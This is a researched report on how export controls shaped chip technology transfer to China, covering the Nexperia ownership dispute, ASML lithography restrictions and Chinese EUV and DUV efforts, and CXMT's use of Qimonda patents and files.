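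In early June the Dutch ministry warned Nexperia that new US restrictions could badly hurt its business. On 12 June, American officials told Dutch diplomats it was "problematic" that the company's Chinese owner was still its chief executive, according to minutes cited in DutchNews.nl's *US officials had warned about “problematic” Nexperia in June* (2025). ABC17 News reported from the same minutes that the officials thought it "almost certain that the CEO will have to be replaced" before Nexperia could qualify for an exemption. Zhang, the chief executive, declined to resign.

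The rule was in force only briefly before BIS suspended it in November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. The suspension was meant to last a year, and BIS has since extended it by only two months, to 10 January 2027. BIS has not yet considered the public comments on the rule and says it will do so in later rulemaking. Unless BIS acts again, the rule takes effect again in January in its original form.

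### The minister's order and the court's measures

On 30 September 2025, a day after BIS released the affiliates rule, the Dutch economics minister, Vincent Karremans, issued an order under the Goods Availability Act. No minister had used this emergency supply law since 1952, according to the Dutch government's *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025). For up to a year, the order let him block any decision that might harm Nexperia's production, know-how or survival, though ordinary production could continue. He kept the order confidential until news of it got out on 12 October, and two days later he explained it to parliament in a letter, *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025).

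The Dutch state took no shares in Nexperia and appointed no managers, although press reports often said it had seized the company. Karremans rejected that claim in the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' second *Brief van de Minister van Economische Zaken* (2025), dated 19 November, and described the state as a supervisor that could stop certain decisions. His description is legally accurate, but the state's veto over moving assets, patents and staff took away much of what an owner can normally do.

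He didn't use investment screening. The Dutch screening law applies when control of a sensitive company changes or when someone acquires significant influence over it, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025). Wingtech had owned all of Nexperia for years, and no sale was under way. An owner moving a company's assets abroad does not trigger such a review, however serious the consequences.

Separately, on 1 October several of Nexperia's other directors petitioned the Enterprise Chamber, a division of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal that hears disputes about how companies are run. They had been considering this before the minister acted, according to CMS. The court imposed its first measures the same day and, after an emergency hearing, ruled again on 7 October. It suspended Zhang, appointed an outside director with the deciding vote, and transferred all but one of Nexperia's shares to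 an administrator. Wingtech's subsidiary Yuching Holding still owns the transferred shares but can't vote them. It kept one share so that it could attend shareholders' meetings and receive shareholder information.

The minister was protecting Europe's supply of chips, while the court had to decide whether Nexperia's management was serving the company. Karremans suspended his order on 19 November, and from then on Nexperia only had to tell him about transfers of equipment and knowledge between its sites. But the court's measures remained in place, so Wingtech did not get its company back.

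The Dutch state joined the court case as an interested party to explain the minister's order, and Karremans later cited the court's measures as one reason he could safely suspend it. Wingtech appealed against the rulings of 1 October, complaining about the state's role and about decisions taken "in a single day", according to Just Auto's *Wingtech takes Nexperia control battle*. The court has since said that the minister's order played no part in its reasoning.

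### What Zhang allegedly planned to move

The best-documented allegation concerns WingSkySemi, a company Zhang founded in 2020, and its factory in Shanghai. About three years later, Nexperia agreed to buy silicon wafers from the company. Techzine's *Nexperia live blog* reports that court documents indicate Zhang pushed for orders worth $200 million when Nexperia needed wafers worth $70 million to $80 million. If so, Nexperia was financing its chief executive's other business. Karremans said that Zhang owned most of the entity that received Nexperia's assets, that it was outside the Nexperia group, and that the transfers harmed Nexperia's shareholders as well as Europe.

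The allegations about machines and patents have less evidence behind them. Unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *Nexperia Ex-CEO Plan to Move Machines Spurred Dutch Seizure* (2025) said that Zhang planned to ship equipment from sites in Germany and Britain and to transfer patents from the Netherlands to China. The Dutch newspaper NRC, also relying on anonymous sources, put the number at about 500 patent families, each covering one invention in several countries, and dated the preparations to mid-September 2025. NRC also reported that Zhang had passed on British trade secrets about making MOSFETs, a common type of power-switching transistor, and that he meant to close a research centre in Munich and dismiss 40% of the European staff. Karremans made similar claims on the record, saying that Nexperia's wafer production would soon have left Europe if he had not intervened. Zhang has denied the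 allegations.

The patents were probably the part of the alleged plan that would have helped a Chinese factory least. Patents are public, so engineers in Shanghai could already read them, and a transfer would mainly have changed who could sue for infringement or charge licence fees. Production secrets and working machines would have helped a new plant much more, especially if experienced staff came with them.

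On 11 February 2026 the court ruled that there were valid reasons to doubt that Nexperia had been run properly, and ordered an investigation. According to the court's summary, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, it found that the company had handled a conflict of interest without due care. It also saw indications that Zhang had changed the company's strategy "under the threat of upcoming sanctions" without consulting colleagues, that Nexperia had stopped honouring its agreements with the ministry, and that European managers had lost powers and faced dismissal. The summary contains no finding that anyone moved machines or patents to China. The court can decide whether there was mismanagement only after the investigators report, and it said that such investigations often take more than six months.

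Wingtech said it was "profoundly disappointed and strongly dissatisfied" and promised to use every legal means to recover full control of Nexperia (Li, 2026, *China's Wingtech voices 'disappointment' over Dutch court ruling in Nexperia case*). It had already started arbitration against the Netherlands under an investment treaty, seeking up to $8 billion.

### China's export block and the carmakers

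On 4 October 2025, China responded to the Dutch order by requiring an export licence for products leaving Nexperia's Chinese sites. This hurt Nexperia because its plants in Hamburg and Manchester process the silicon wafers, but plants in Asia cut them up, package the chips and test them. About 70% of Nexperia's shipments came from one packaging plant in Dongguan, in southern China, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). Nexperia's plants in Malaysia and the Philippines kept working normally but were too small to replace it.

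Carmakers use Nexperia's chips in large numbers, with around 2,000 in each Volkswagen, according to Techzine. At the end of October Volkswagen had enough for little more than a week, and the head of the European carmakers' association said some manufacturers had only a few days' supply. Karremans told parliament that production had stopped at some of Nexperia's customers. A missing two-cent transistor can delay a whole car because the manufacturer has to test any replacement before using it.

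A second stoppage began on 26 October, when Nexperia's Dutch headquarters stopped sending wafers to the company's Dongguan plant, saying that local managers had broken the payment terms. Nexperia also warned customers that it could no longer vouch for the authenticity or quality of products that had left China after 13 October.

The governments backed down fairly quickly. On 1 November the United States and China announced a deal under which China would grant exemptions from its export block. BIS suspended the affiliates rule on 10 November, and Karremans suspended his order on 19 November. But carmakers were still short of Nexperia's chips in February 2026, according to Business Reporter's *Dutch court orders Nexperia investigation, upholds decisions including Chinese CEO suspension*. By then much of the trouble came from the split between the company's two halves, which the US-China deal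 couldn't fix.

### Two companies, two courts

The Chinese subsidiaries stopped taking instructions from Nexperia's head office in Nijmegen. In a statement in May, Nexperia (2026) accused their managers of refusing to pay other parts of the group, opening unauthorised bank accounts and misappropriating company seals, which Chinese companies use to sign documents. Wingtech accused the Dutch side of building a supply chain outside China to shut Wingtech out permanently. Nexperia is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines, but it would need to do so whatever its intentions, because it has lost access to its Dongguan plant.

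Both sides have lost money. Nexperia removed five Chinese subsidiaries from its accounts for the last quarter of 2025 and recorded one-off losses of $1.18 billion for the year. In the first nine months of 2026, Wingtech made a net loss of 623 million yuan and its revenue fell by 93%, to 2.1 billion yuan. That fall of about 28 billion yuan is roughly twice Nexperia's annual revenue, so the dispute can't be the main cause, although Yicai Global attributes the fall to it. Wingtech had also been selling its phone-assembly business, which probably explains most of the rest.

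In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and several individuals in Dongguan, seeking 8 billion yuan and the restoration of its control over Nexperia. Wingtech disclosed on 1 September that the court had frozen about 2.14 billion yuan (some $320 million) of assets belonging to Nexperia and its equipment subsidiary ITEC, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026). The freeze covers Nexperia's shares in four Chinese subsidiaries and ITEC's shares in a fifth. This pretrial precaution does not decide the dispute, but it makes it harder for Nexperia to sell those companies or use them as collateral. On 2 November the same court issued another order, which Wingtech could use against sales of Nexperia's patents or other assets.

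*Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain* (Li, 2026) reports that Nexperia brought its own $2 billion claim against Wingtech and three other defendants, alleging that they had set up a competing supply chain in China. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber granted Nexperia additional interim measures, ordering Wingtech to withdraw two of its claims in Dongguan within seven days, not to enforce the order of 2 November, and to stop obstructing Nexperia's financing, patent licensing and partnerships. According to Wingtech, most breaches carry a fine of €5 million each or per day, up to €300 million in total (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026).

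Wingtech will appeal the Dutch court's ruling, which it regards as an attempt to stop a Chinese lawsuit and says has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). It also warned that anyone who helps to violate the Chinese orders may be liable under Chinese law. A bank or buyer with business in both countries could therefore have to defy one court to obey the other, which is likely to discourage investors.

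The November ruling allows the court-appointed officials who oversee Nexperia to look for investors. They are asking about interest in either a majority or a minority stake and say they have not decided to reduce Wingtech's ownership. Wingtech, however, says the officials wrote to it proposing a structure called "Two Circles", in which Wingtech would keep the Chinese companies and outside investors would take control of everything else, leaving Wingtech with a minority stake there. Wingtech rejected this as expropriation. The officials say that Wingtech misrepresented confidential talks and that they are not currently seeking to divide the company, though they acknowledge that it is already divided in practice.

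### What ownership conveyed

After October 2025, each side kept roughly the parts of Nexperia that its own country's courts could reach. Wingtech kept the packaging plants at Dongguan and Wuxi, with their staff and many of their customers, but lost the use of the wafer plants, the European research centres and the headquarters' data, although it owned these just as fully. Its shares gave it lasting control only of what was already in China, and the Dongguan plant was there before Wingtech bought the company.

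Replacing Nexperia's European wafers was the best test of how much know-how had moved. After the European supply stopped in October 2025, Nexperia's Chinese arm worked with Chinese manufacturers on 12-inch wafers, which are larger than those Nexperia uses in Europe. It had made small batches by March 2026. In July and August, nine or ten months after the supply stopped, it reached risk production, the first runs in volume before a process is fully proven. A 12-inch wafer also yields 2.2 to 2.5 times as many chips as an 8-inch one, about in line with its larger area, so the replacement may end up cheaper than the original.

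These are the Chinese company's own figures, and the recovery looks less complete compared with earlier output. Nexperia China delivered more than 40 billion chips in 11 months, according to China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026). If Dongguan used to handle 70% of the group's 110 billion chips a year, it would have shipped about 70 billion in 11 months. Some of the 40 billion must have been made from European wafers already in stock.

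Still, a delay of under a year is short. One possible reason is that Chinese factories could already make simple transistors, and the US controls on chipmaking machines are aimed at far more advanced plants. Another is that Chinese ownership may already have passed on the know-how, if Zhang's Shanghai factory learned from its contract with Nexperia or from the British trade secrets he allegedly took. The first reason would probably be enough by itself. Either way, we can't learn much from the episode about AI processors, which need machines that Chinese firms can't freely buy and production skills that Nexperia never had.

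### How export control and investment screening met

Wingtech took over Nexperia before BIS listed it, and the takeover was the reason for the listing. This is the reverse of the usual claim that export controls pushed Chinese companies into takeovers. Under the affiliates rule, Nexperia then risked losing American supplies as long as Wingtech owned at least half of it. The United States could therefore put pressure on the owner of a Dutch company, even though it had no power to review the original sale. Governments normally address concerns about foreign ownership through investment screening, before a deal closes.

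Karremans said that he acted without instructions from any other country. The timing gives reason to doubt him, as do the minutes of the June meeting, in which American officials said they expected Zhang to be replaced. But the Dutch government may have had its own reason to intervene. The coming US rule threatened Nexperia's business, and Zhang allegedly began moving the company's assets out of its reach. This explanation fits the court's finding that Zhang apparently changed strategy under the threat of sanctions. If this explanation is right, an export control helped cause the transfer of technology that BIS had accused Wingtech of seeking. It can't be the whole explanation, because the contract with Zhang's Shanghai factory predated Wingtech's listing by about a year.

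The same pressure now affects the search for investors. The officials argue that returning control to Wingtech would endanger Nexperia because of export controls and other policies in several of its main markets. If the affiliates rule returned on 10 January 2027, Nexperia would probably fall under it, because Yuching still owns the shares even though the court's administrator holds the votes. A sale that reduced Wingtech's stake to below 50% would put Nexperia outside the rule, provided the other investors weren't on a US list themselves.

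## Lithography machines: from importing them to copying them

Nexperia's Chinese arm replaced its European wafers within a year, probably because Chinese plants could already make simple transistors. The lithography machines that print advanced chips are much harder to replace, and the Dutch company ASML makes nearly all of them. When governments limited its sales to China, Chinese chipmakers spent record sums on the models ASML could still ship. Engineers in state-backed projects also dismantled lithography parts to learn how to build their own machines. By late 2026 they had a handful of DUV machines on trial and an EUV prototype. The prototype produces light but had made no working chips when its existence became public.

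### How the machine prints a pattern

A factory builds a chip in layers. For each layer, it coats the silicon wafer with photoresist, a film that reacts to light. The lithography machine then projects a shrunken image of the mask, a plate carrying the circuit pattern, onto the film. Developing the film removes part of it, and an etching machine cuts away the material it no longer protects. Each layer must line up with those beneath it, and a misalignment of a few nanometres, called overlay error, can ruin an advanced chip.

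How fine a pattern the machine can print depends on three numbers:

half-pitch = k1 × wavelength / numerical aperture

The half-pitch, again, is half the spacing between neighbouring lines. The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the lens or mirror gathers. The factor k1 covers everything else, including the photoresist, the design of the mask and the angle of the light. It cannot fall below 0.25 in a single exposure, and a good factory gets it down to about 0.3. With that value:

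- immersion DUV prints 0.3 × 193 / 1.35 = about 43 nm;
- EUV prints 0.3 × 13.5 / 0.33 = about 12 nm.

Immersion machines have a thin layer of water between the lens and the wafer. In air the numerical aperture can't exceed 1, and the best dry machines reach about 0.93, which lets them print features of 62 nm. Water raises the limit because it bends light more than air does. The EUV wavelength is 14 times shorter than the DUV one, but the pattern is only about 3.5 times finer because EUV mirrors gather a much narrower cone of light. ASML's newest EUV machines have an aperture of 0.55 and could print features of about 7 nm.

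These half-pitches do not match the names of the manufacturing generations. The tightest wiring in a typical "28 nm" process has a half-pitch of about 45 nm, so an immersion DUV machine can print it in one exposure. In a typical "7 nm" process it is about 20 nm, which is too fine for an immersion DUV machine to print in one exposure but easy for an EUV machine.

EUV light is difficult to produce. ASML's machines fire lasers at molten tin 50,000 times a second, creating a plasma at 200,000 °C that gives off the light, according to Reuters' *Inside China’s ‘Manhattan Project’ to rival Western chip power* (2025). Most of the light is lost before it reaches the wafer, because even a very good EUV mirror reflects only about 70% of it. After ten mirrors, about 3% is left. A weak light source therefore slows the machine, because each patch of the wafer needs a longer exposure.

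### Printing finer lines with more exposures

A factory without EUV can print lines with a half-pitch below 43 nm by splitting one layer into several steps, a method called multiple patterning. In the simplest version, the factory prints and etches every second line, coats the wafer again, and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Two exposures can roughly halve the half-pitch, to about 21 nm. In another version, the factory prints lines with a single exposure, deposits a thin film on both sides of each line, and then removes the line, leaving two narrower ones in its place. It usually needs further exposures to cut the new lines to length.

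SMIC, China's largest foundry, uses multiple patterning to make 7 nm chips for Huawei. But this takes more masks, more deposition and etching, and more time on the lithography machine. A machine that exposes 200 wafers an hour finishes only 50 an hour on a layer that needs four exposures. Each extra pattern must also line up with the others. As a hypothetical example, if every extra step ruined 1% of the dies, thirty extra steps would ruin about a quarter of them. ASML's *Strategic report*, part of its annual report for 2025, promotes EUV on the grounds that one exposure replaces several and more of the chips work.

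The refusal to sell EUV machines therefore made 7 nm chips more expensive for China to produce, but not impossible. It also gave Chinese factories a reason to buy more DUV machines, because a factory that exposes each layer several times needs more machines for the same output.

### What China bought

The United States began pressing the Dutch government in 2018 to keep EUV machines out of China. In July 2019 the Dutch cancelled the export licence for a machine meant for SMIC, according to *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS. ASML told Reuters that it has never sold an EUV machine to a customer in China.

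Limits on DUV came later and in stages. The US rules of October 2022 mainly restricted American suppliers and citizens, so Washington asked the Netherlands and Japan to tighten their own rules. From September 2023 the Dutch government required an export licence for ASML's NXT:2000i and later immersion machines. In October 2023 the United States extended its controls to two older models, the 1970i and 1980i, if they were going to advanced Chinese plants. The Dutch took over the licensing of those two models in September 2024.

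ASML could still sell some machines that needed a licence. According to heise online's *Lithography systems*, it was still allowed to sell a version of the 1980i to China in late 2025. HardverFokusz's *ASML* (2026), an article on a small Hungarian technology site, describes practically every model launched since 2013 as barred, which seems too strong.

Chinese spending rose steeply while these rules were being developed. The figures for 2022 and 2023 come from ASML's earlier annual reports. The later euro amounts are ASML's total sales multiplied by China's share.

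| Year | China's share of ASML's net sales | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 14% | €2.9 billion |
| 2023 | 26% | €7.3 billion |
| 2024 | 36% | €10.2 billion |
| 2025 | 29% | €9.5 billion |
| 2026 (forecast) | about 20% | €8.8–9.0 billion |

Press reports often give higher percentages because they count only machines, not servicing. By that measure, China's share was 49% in the first half of 2024, according to HardverFokusz, and still 42% in the third quarter of 2025, according to ICT Business' *ASML Expects Significant Sales Drop in China*.

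The 2026 forecast combines two statements from October. ASML expected China to provide about 20% of its sales for the year (Zhang, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*, 2026) and expected total sales of €44–45 billion (Xinhua, *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028*, 2026). China's share has fallen by almost a third since 2025, but its spending has fallen by only about 6%, because AI has raised ASML's sales everywhere else. A year earlier, ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, expected sales in China to "decline significantly" in 2026 (Free Malaysia Today, *Dutch tech giant ASML says China sales to dip ‘signficantly’ in 2026*, 2025), but they have fallen less than he expected. 宁 (*ASML预计2026年中国市场净销售额占比约20%*, 2026) attributes the extra demand mainly to Chinese makers of logic chips.

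CSIS thinks the surge most likely happened because Chinese firms expected tighter rules and bought early. In July 2024 the heads of ASML and ASM, another Dutch equipment maker, told investors that Chinese customers were struggling to "digest" what they had bought, which suggests that many machines had not yet been installed. Stockpiling can't explain the whole surge. ASML said in 2023 that it was also filling Chinese orders from 2022 and earlier, and China was building many new factories for simpler chips. HardverFokusz puts Chinese purchases of DUV machines in 2024 and 2025 at about $13 billion and the stockpile at more than 300 machines. The purchase figure fits easily within ASML's China sales for those years, but the stockpile figure is less certain because it is an estimate with no stated method.

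### Parts, servicing and used machines

A lithography machine needs spare parts and regular adjustment for as long as it runs, so the big equipment makers have large service businesses. Before October 2022, they could also help plan and troubleshoot an advanced Chinese plant. Industry sources told CSIS that the equipment makers sometimes developed the production process under contract.

The 2022 limits on US citizens cover servicing at advanced plants, but servicing plants that make older kinds of chip was still legal as of November 2024. Chinese firms stocked up on spare parts as well as machines, but the parts will run out, and they can't replace an engineer who knows why a lens has drifted out of adjustment. A government that cut off all servicing could therefore reduce the output of machines that ASML delivered years ago.

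Used machines are harder to control. About 95% of the systems ASML has sold in the past 30 years are still in use, and many customers sell the ones they no longer need. ASML refurbishes some of these. People who spoke to Reuters said that banks also auction old chipmaking equipment, and that buyers sometimes used chains of intermediaries to hide who wanted the parts. Reuters found that auctions in China had sold older ASML machines as recently as October 2025.

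### The EUV prototype in Shenzhen

In December 2025 Reuters reported that a secret project in Shenzhen had completed a working EUV prototype early that year. It generated EUV light but had not produced working chips. The prototype fills nearly a whole factory floor, while ASML's most advanced EUV machines are about the size of a school bus. The engineers failed to match ASML's compact design and made theirs larger to get more power. The government runs the project, and Huawei coordinates the companies and research institutes, involving thousands of engineers.

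Reuters described the prototype as the result of reverse-engineering, although no Chinese customer had ever bought an EUV machine to take apart. The team made up for this partly by hiring former ASML engineers, including recently retired people born in China. Reuters' sources said that copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without them. In 2019 China began a drive to recruit chip experts working abroad, with signing bonuses starting at 3 million yuan (about $420,000). One recruit received an identity card in a false name along with his bonus, then recognised former colleagues who were also working under aliases.

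The project also learned by studying parts. It salvaged components from older ASML machines, bought parts from ASML's suppliers on second-hand markets, and used export-restricted components from the Japanese companies Nikon and Canon. Canon said it was not aware of this and Nikon declined to comment. Some of these parts were probably diverted illegally. A team of about 100 recent graduates takes apart components of EUV and DUV machines and tries to put them back together. A camera films each desk, and anyone who reassembles a part successfully gets a bonus.

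ASML has few ways to stop its former employees from helping China copy its machines. They sign confidentiality agreements, but ASML has had trouble enforcing these across borders, and European privacy law limits how far it can track former employees. In 2019 it won $845 million in a trade-secrets case against a former engineer, who filed for bankruptcy and continued to operate in Beijing. The best-known recruit is Lin Nan, who led work on light sources at ASML. He left the Netherlands in 2021 for a laser laboratory in Shanghai, where his team filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. Asia Times found no public evidence that he worked on the Shenzhen prototype.

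The weakest part of the prototype is its optics. The German company Zeiss makes all of ASML's lenses and mirrors under an exclusive arrangement, and ASML acknowledges that it would effectively have to stop doing business if Zeiss stopped supplying it for long. An institute in Changchun fed EUV light into the prototype's optical system, which made the machine operational, but the optics still needed a lot of refinement. The institute has advertised "uncapped" salaries for lithography researchers with doctorates.

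Most of the details about the prototype come from two people whom Reuters did not name, though others confirmed particular points. The Chinese authorities and Huawei did not respond to Reuters. Public documents, including Lin's patents, the job advertisements and the auction listings, confirm that a large effort exists but not that the machine works. The Global Times, a state-aligned newspaper, criticised Reuters for relying on unnamed sources but, as Asia Times noted, did not deny that the laboratory exists. Chinese media had already reported in March 2025 that Huawei was testing an EUV machine, though they placed it in nearby Dongguan. This evidence makes it fairly likely that a prototype exists, but how well it performs is much less certain.

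### Light, wafers and factories

An EUV lithography machine must produce EUV light and focus it accurately enough to print a fine pattern on a wafer. A factory must then repeat this thousands of times a day, with each layer in the right place and enough working chips to justify the cost. There is good public evidence only that China can produce the light, and at low power.

Asia Times reports that ASML's light source can deliver nearly 600 watts, compared with about 100 watts for a system at the Harbin Institute of Technology. The Harbin system vaporises tin with a laser, then passes an electric discharge through it. Some analysts think this method will be hard to scale up, and engineers mostly use it to inspect masks and test materials. Lin's team, like ASML, uses a laser to turn tin droplets into plasma, but it uses a solid-state laser instead of ASML's carbon dioxide laser. The team reported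 turning 3.42% of the laser's energy into usable EUV light, compared with a commercial standard of 5.5%. At 3.42%, a 600-watt source would need a laser of at least 17.5 kilowatts.

In October 2026, the Shanghai start-up Langdao Silex showed a newer prototype, an EUV light source with an output of 15 watts, and claimed that 90% of its parts were Chinese. Li (2026), in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W*, said mass production was three to five years away and named power and long-term stability as the main problems. The company specifies more than 100 hours of continuous operation, according to EconoTimes' *Langdao Displays EUV Light-Source Prototype in Shanghai* (2026), but a factory needs its machines to run for months.

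ASML's current standard EUV machine processes 220 wafers an hour. As a rough estimate, if speed fell in proportion to power, 100 watts would allow about 37 wafers an hour and 15 watts between 5 and 6. A slow machine could still be useful to a government that cares more about supply than cost, provided the wafers were good. But the Harbin and Langdao figures don't measure image quality, and Reuters gave no power figure for the Shenzhen prototype.

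Forecasts of when China will have a complete machine differ widely. The Chinese government wants working chips from the Shenzhen prototype by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubt that China can build a commercially viable EUV machine within a decade. Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul suspects that the announcements are partly meant to persuade Washington that its restrictions are pointless. Kim Hyung-joon of Seoul National University points out that state-funded projects need to show results. Both motives would explain Langdao's public display better than the Shenzhen project, where staff worked under false names.

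These forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because making a working chip is much easier than building a viable machine. ASML built its first EUV prototype in 2001, and its customers began producing commercial chips with EUV in 2019. If China took as long after its own prototype, it would produce commercial chips in 2043. It should be faster, since its engineers know that the method works and some of them helped develop it. Jeff Koch, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis and a former ASML engineer, told Reuters that a Chinese EUV machine was technically feasible and "just a question of timeline".

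### The domestic immersion machine

China is further along with immersion DUV, which needs neither a vacuum nor EUV mirrors. In July 2026 the news site The Information reported that a state-backed company in Shanghai had begun producing immersion DUV machines. The company planned to make about five in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027, for customers including SMIC, the foundry Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT. A day later Potkin, citing a single source, identified the company as Shanghai Aishengna Electronic Technology in *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools*.

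Aishengna was founded in August 2023 with registered capital of 7 billion yuan (about $1 billion) from two state-owned shareholders. According to Potkin's source, it has absorbed teams from two older lithography companies, Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) and Yuliangsheng. SMEE was long China's main lithography company. Yuliangsheng, an affiliate of the Huawei-backed equipment maker SiCarrier, began testing a DUV prototype in 2025. Company records support part of this account by showing that Aishengna and Yuliangsheng share an address in Shanghai. Aishengna has no website and has disclosed nothing about its operations.

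Reports differ on how far it has got. Potkin's source expected more testing and said that the machine was far from matching ASML's. Two days later, *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (DIGITIMES, 2026) reported that Aishengna had already delivered its first five machines and that factories were testing them. If so, it had delivered the whole year's planned output by July. Either way, five machines are few for what several reports call "mass production". ASML sold 535 systems in 2025, including measuring and inspection machines as well as lithography ones.

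The news came a month after the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted that China would not make immersion machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) presented the five machines as an embarrassment for the forecasters. The machines are a surprise, but twenty a year is still far from commercial scale. If Chinese factories really hold 300 imported machines in reserve, Aishengna would need 15 years at that rate to build as many.

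Analysts at JP Morgan Chase similarly argued that volume production needs machines that align layers accurately, work quickly and stay reliable over thousands of wafer runs, and that building a few machines does not show they can do this. Accurate alignment matters most for multiple patterning, so a domestic machine might be adequate for 28 nm chips, which need one exposure for most layers, and still fail at 7 nm. James (2026), in *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV*, expects the first viable Chinese machine for 7 nm chips in 2038. According to James, Chinese suppliers also have less than 1% of the market for the photoresist that immersion lithography uses. A factory equipped with Chinese machines would therefore still depend on imported photoresist.

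Earlier announcements are a reason for caution too. Ahn said that China claimed a few years ago to have developed a machine using the same 193 nm light, but that he had not yet heard of anyone using it in mass production. Fouquet said in October 2026 that Chinese lithography companies had not made significant progress and lacked drive, according to Caixin's *光刻机巨头ASML三季度营收创新高 开始接洽2030年订单* (2026). He knows the technology well, but he was also reassuring investors, and ASML's share price had fallen by more than 7% in a day when news of the Chinese machines broke.

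### Buying and copying at the same time

China planned to build its own lithography machines before the export controls began. According to CSIS, a government roadmap from September 2015 called for China to produce immersion DUV machines before 2025 and EUV machines before 2030. Aishengna's machines came a year or more after the DUV deadline. The EUV deadline is close to the date by which people inside the Shenzhen project think working chips are realistic.

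The controls probably made the effort bigger and more urgent. In April 2018 the United States stopped sales of American chips to ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company, and Chinese leaders treated this as a turning point. The recruitment drive for foreign-trained experts began in 2019, the year SMIC lost its EUV machine. Also in 2019, the memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 of its own and its suppliers' staff to remove American technology from its production, although no significant US controls yet applied to it. These events are better evidence of a shift toward copying than the history of takeovers, because most of those deals came before the controls. In lithography, a takeover was not realistic because ASML is far too large for a Chinese fund to buy.

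A stronger wish to copy foreign machines does not guarantee that Chinese companies will copy them faster. CSIS points out that the 2022 rules also stopped Chinese equipment makers from getting American components and expert advice, which had been generally legal until then. In 2023 Chinese companies supplied only 9.6% of the chipmaking equipment that customers in China bought, by CSIS's count, or 15% by that of the research firm Bernstein. Almost all of this Chinese-supplied equipment was for older kinds of chip.

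The delay is already long for EUV machines. SMIC could have had its first one in 2019 or 2020. If the Shenzhen prototype produces working chips in 2030, China will have lost about ten years, and it will lose more before a factory can use such machines in volume. The delay has been much shorter for older DUV machines because sales were never fully blocked. Chinese factories bought them before each new rule and kept buying them afterwards.

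ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the MATCH Act, a bill in the US Congress to restrict DUV sales further, would backfire by speeding up the development of Chinese competitors. ASML has a financial interest in saying this, with about €9 billion a year at risk, but the effect is plausible. A new machine has faults that appear only in production, and its maker needs a customer willing to lose wafers while engineers fix them. A factory that can still buy from ASML has little reason to accept those losses. A ban would give Aishengna more willing customers, but for years the company could supply only a few of them. The rest would have to rely on imported machines with fewer and fewer spare parts.

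## CXMT: bought patents, hired engineers and computer memory

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) makes computer memory in Hefei, in eastern China. When a Hefei investment fund and the chip designer GigaDevice founded it in 2016, it had no background in memory, as CDRinfo pointed out. Ten years later it was the world's fourth-largest memory maker. CXMT could order machines from foreign suppliers, but they didn't come with a working process for making memory. It developed one using a bankrupt German company's files and the experience of engineers it hired abroad. South Korean courts have found that Samsung's trade secrets also reached CXMT.

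### DRAM and high-bandwidth memory

DRAM, a computer's working memory, stores each bit in a cell made of a capacitor, which holds electric charge, and a transistor, which acts as a switch. The charge leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite every bit many times a second. As the cells shrink, the capacitor must become deeper or taller to hold enough charge. Some manufacturers used to dig it into the silicon as a trench, but the industry settled on building it above the transistor, as a stacked capacitor.

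High-bandwidth memory (HBM) uses the same kind of cell. The manufacturer etches thousands of holes through each die, fills them with metal to make vertical wires, grinds the dies thin and bonds them in a stack. A stack of HBM3E, the generation CXMT is now trying to make, has 1,024 data connections that each carry 9.2 gigabits a second, or about 1.2 terabytes a second in total. A DDR5 module, the kind in a new PC, carries about 48 gigabytes a second.

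That difference matters because a language model typically must reread its stored numbers from memory for each word it writes. If those numbers take up 24 gigabytes, one HBM3E stack can deliver them 50 times a second, while the DDR5 module can do so only twice. AI chips therefore need several HBM stacks each, and a country short of stacks can't finish its AI chips, however many processors its foundries make. The Information's *China's CXMT Makes Breakthrough in Advanced Memory Chips* describes memory as a key constraint on China's own AI processors.

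### Qimonda's patents and files

Qimonda, formerly the memory business of the German chipmaker Infineon, filed for bankruptcy in 2009. In June 2015 Infineon sold most of Qimonda's patents, more than 7,000 including applications, to Polaris, a subsidiary of the Canadian licensing company WiLAN (WiLAN, 2015). CXMT signed two contracts with Polaris in December 2019, one to license some of the DRAM patents and the other to buy others, according to *WiLAN Subsidiary and CXMT Enter into License and Acquisition Agreements*, a statement from WiLAN's parent company (Quarterhill, 2019). The companies did not disclose the price or the number of patents (Caixin Global, 2019). In April 2020 CXMT also licensed DRAM patents from the American company Rambus.

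These contracts came too late to explain CXMT's first chips, which went into production in September 2019. Shilov (2019) described the process as 19 nm in *ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is Ramping up Chinese DRAM Using Qimonda IP*. In 2015 WiLAN put the patents' average remaining life at just over eight years, which would leave only about four when CXMT signed. Anyone can read a patent, so CXMT was mostly buying the right to sell its chips without a lawsuit from Polaris, and patents of its own to bargain with if a rival sued.

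Qimonda's internal files were more useful to engineers. CXMT's chief executive, Zhu Yiming, said in 2019 that the company had secured more than 10 million technical documents and 2.8 terabytes of data through Qimonda, according to Caixin Global (2020). It is unclear who supplied them or what CXMT paid. One person reading a document a minute would need about 80 working years to get through them all. Many probably concerned trench capacitors, which Qimonda used but the industry has abandoned.

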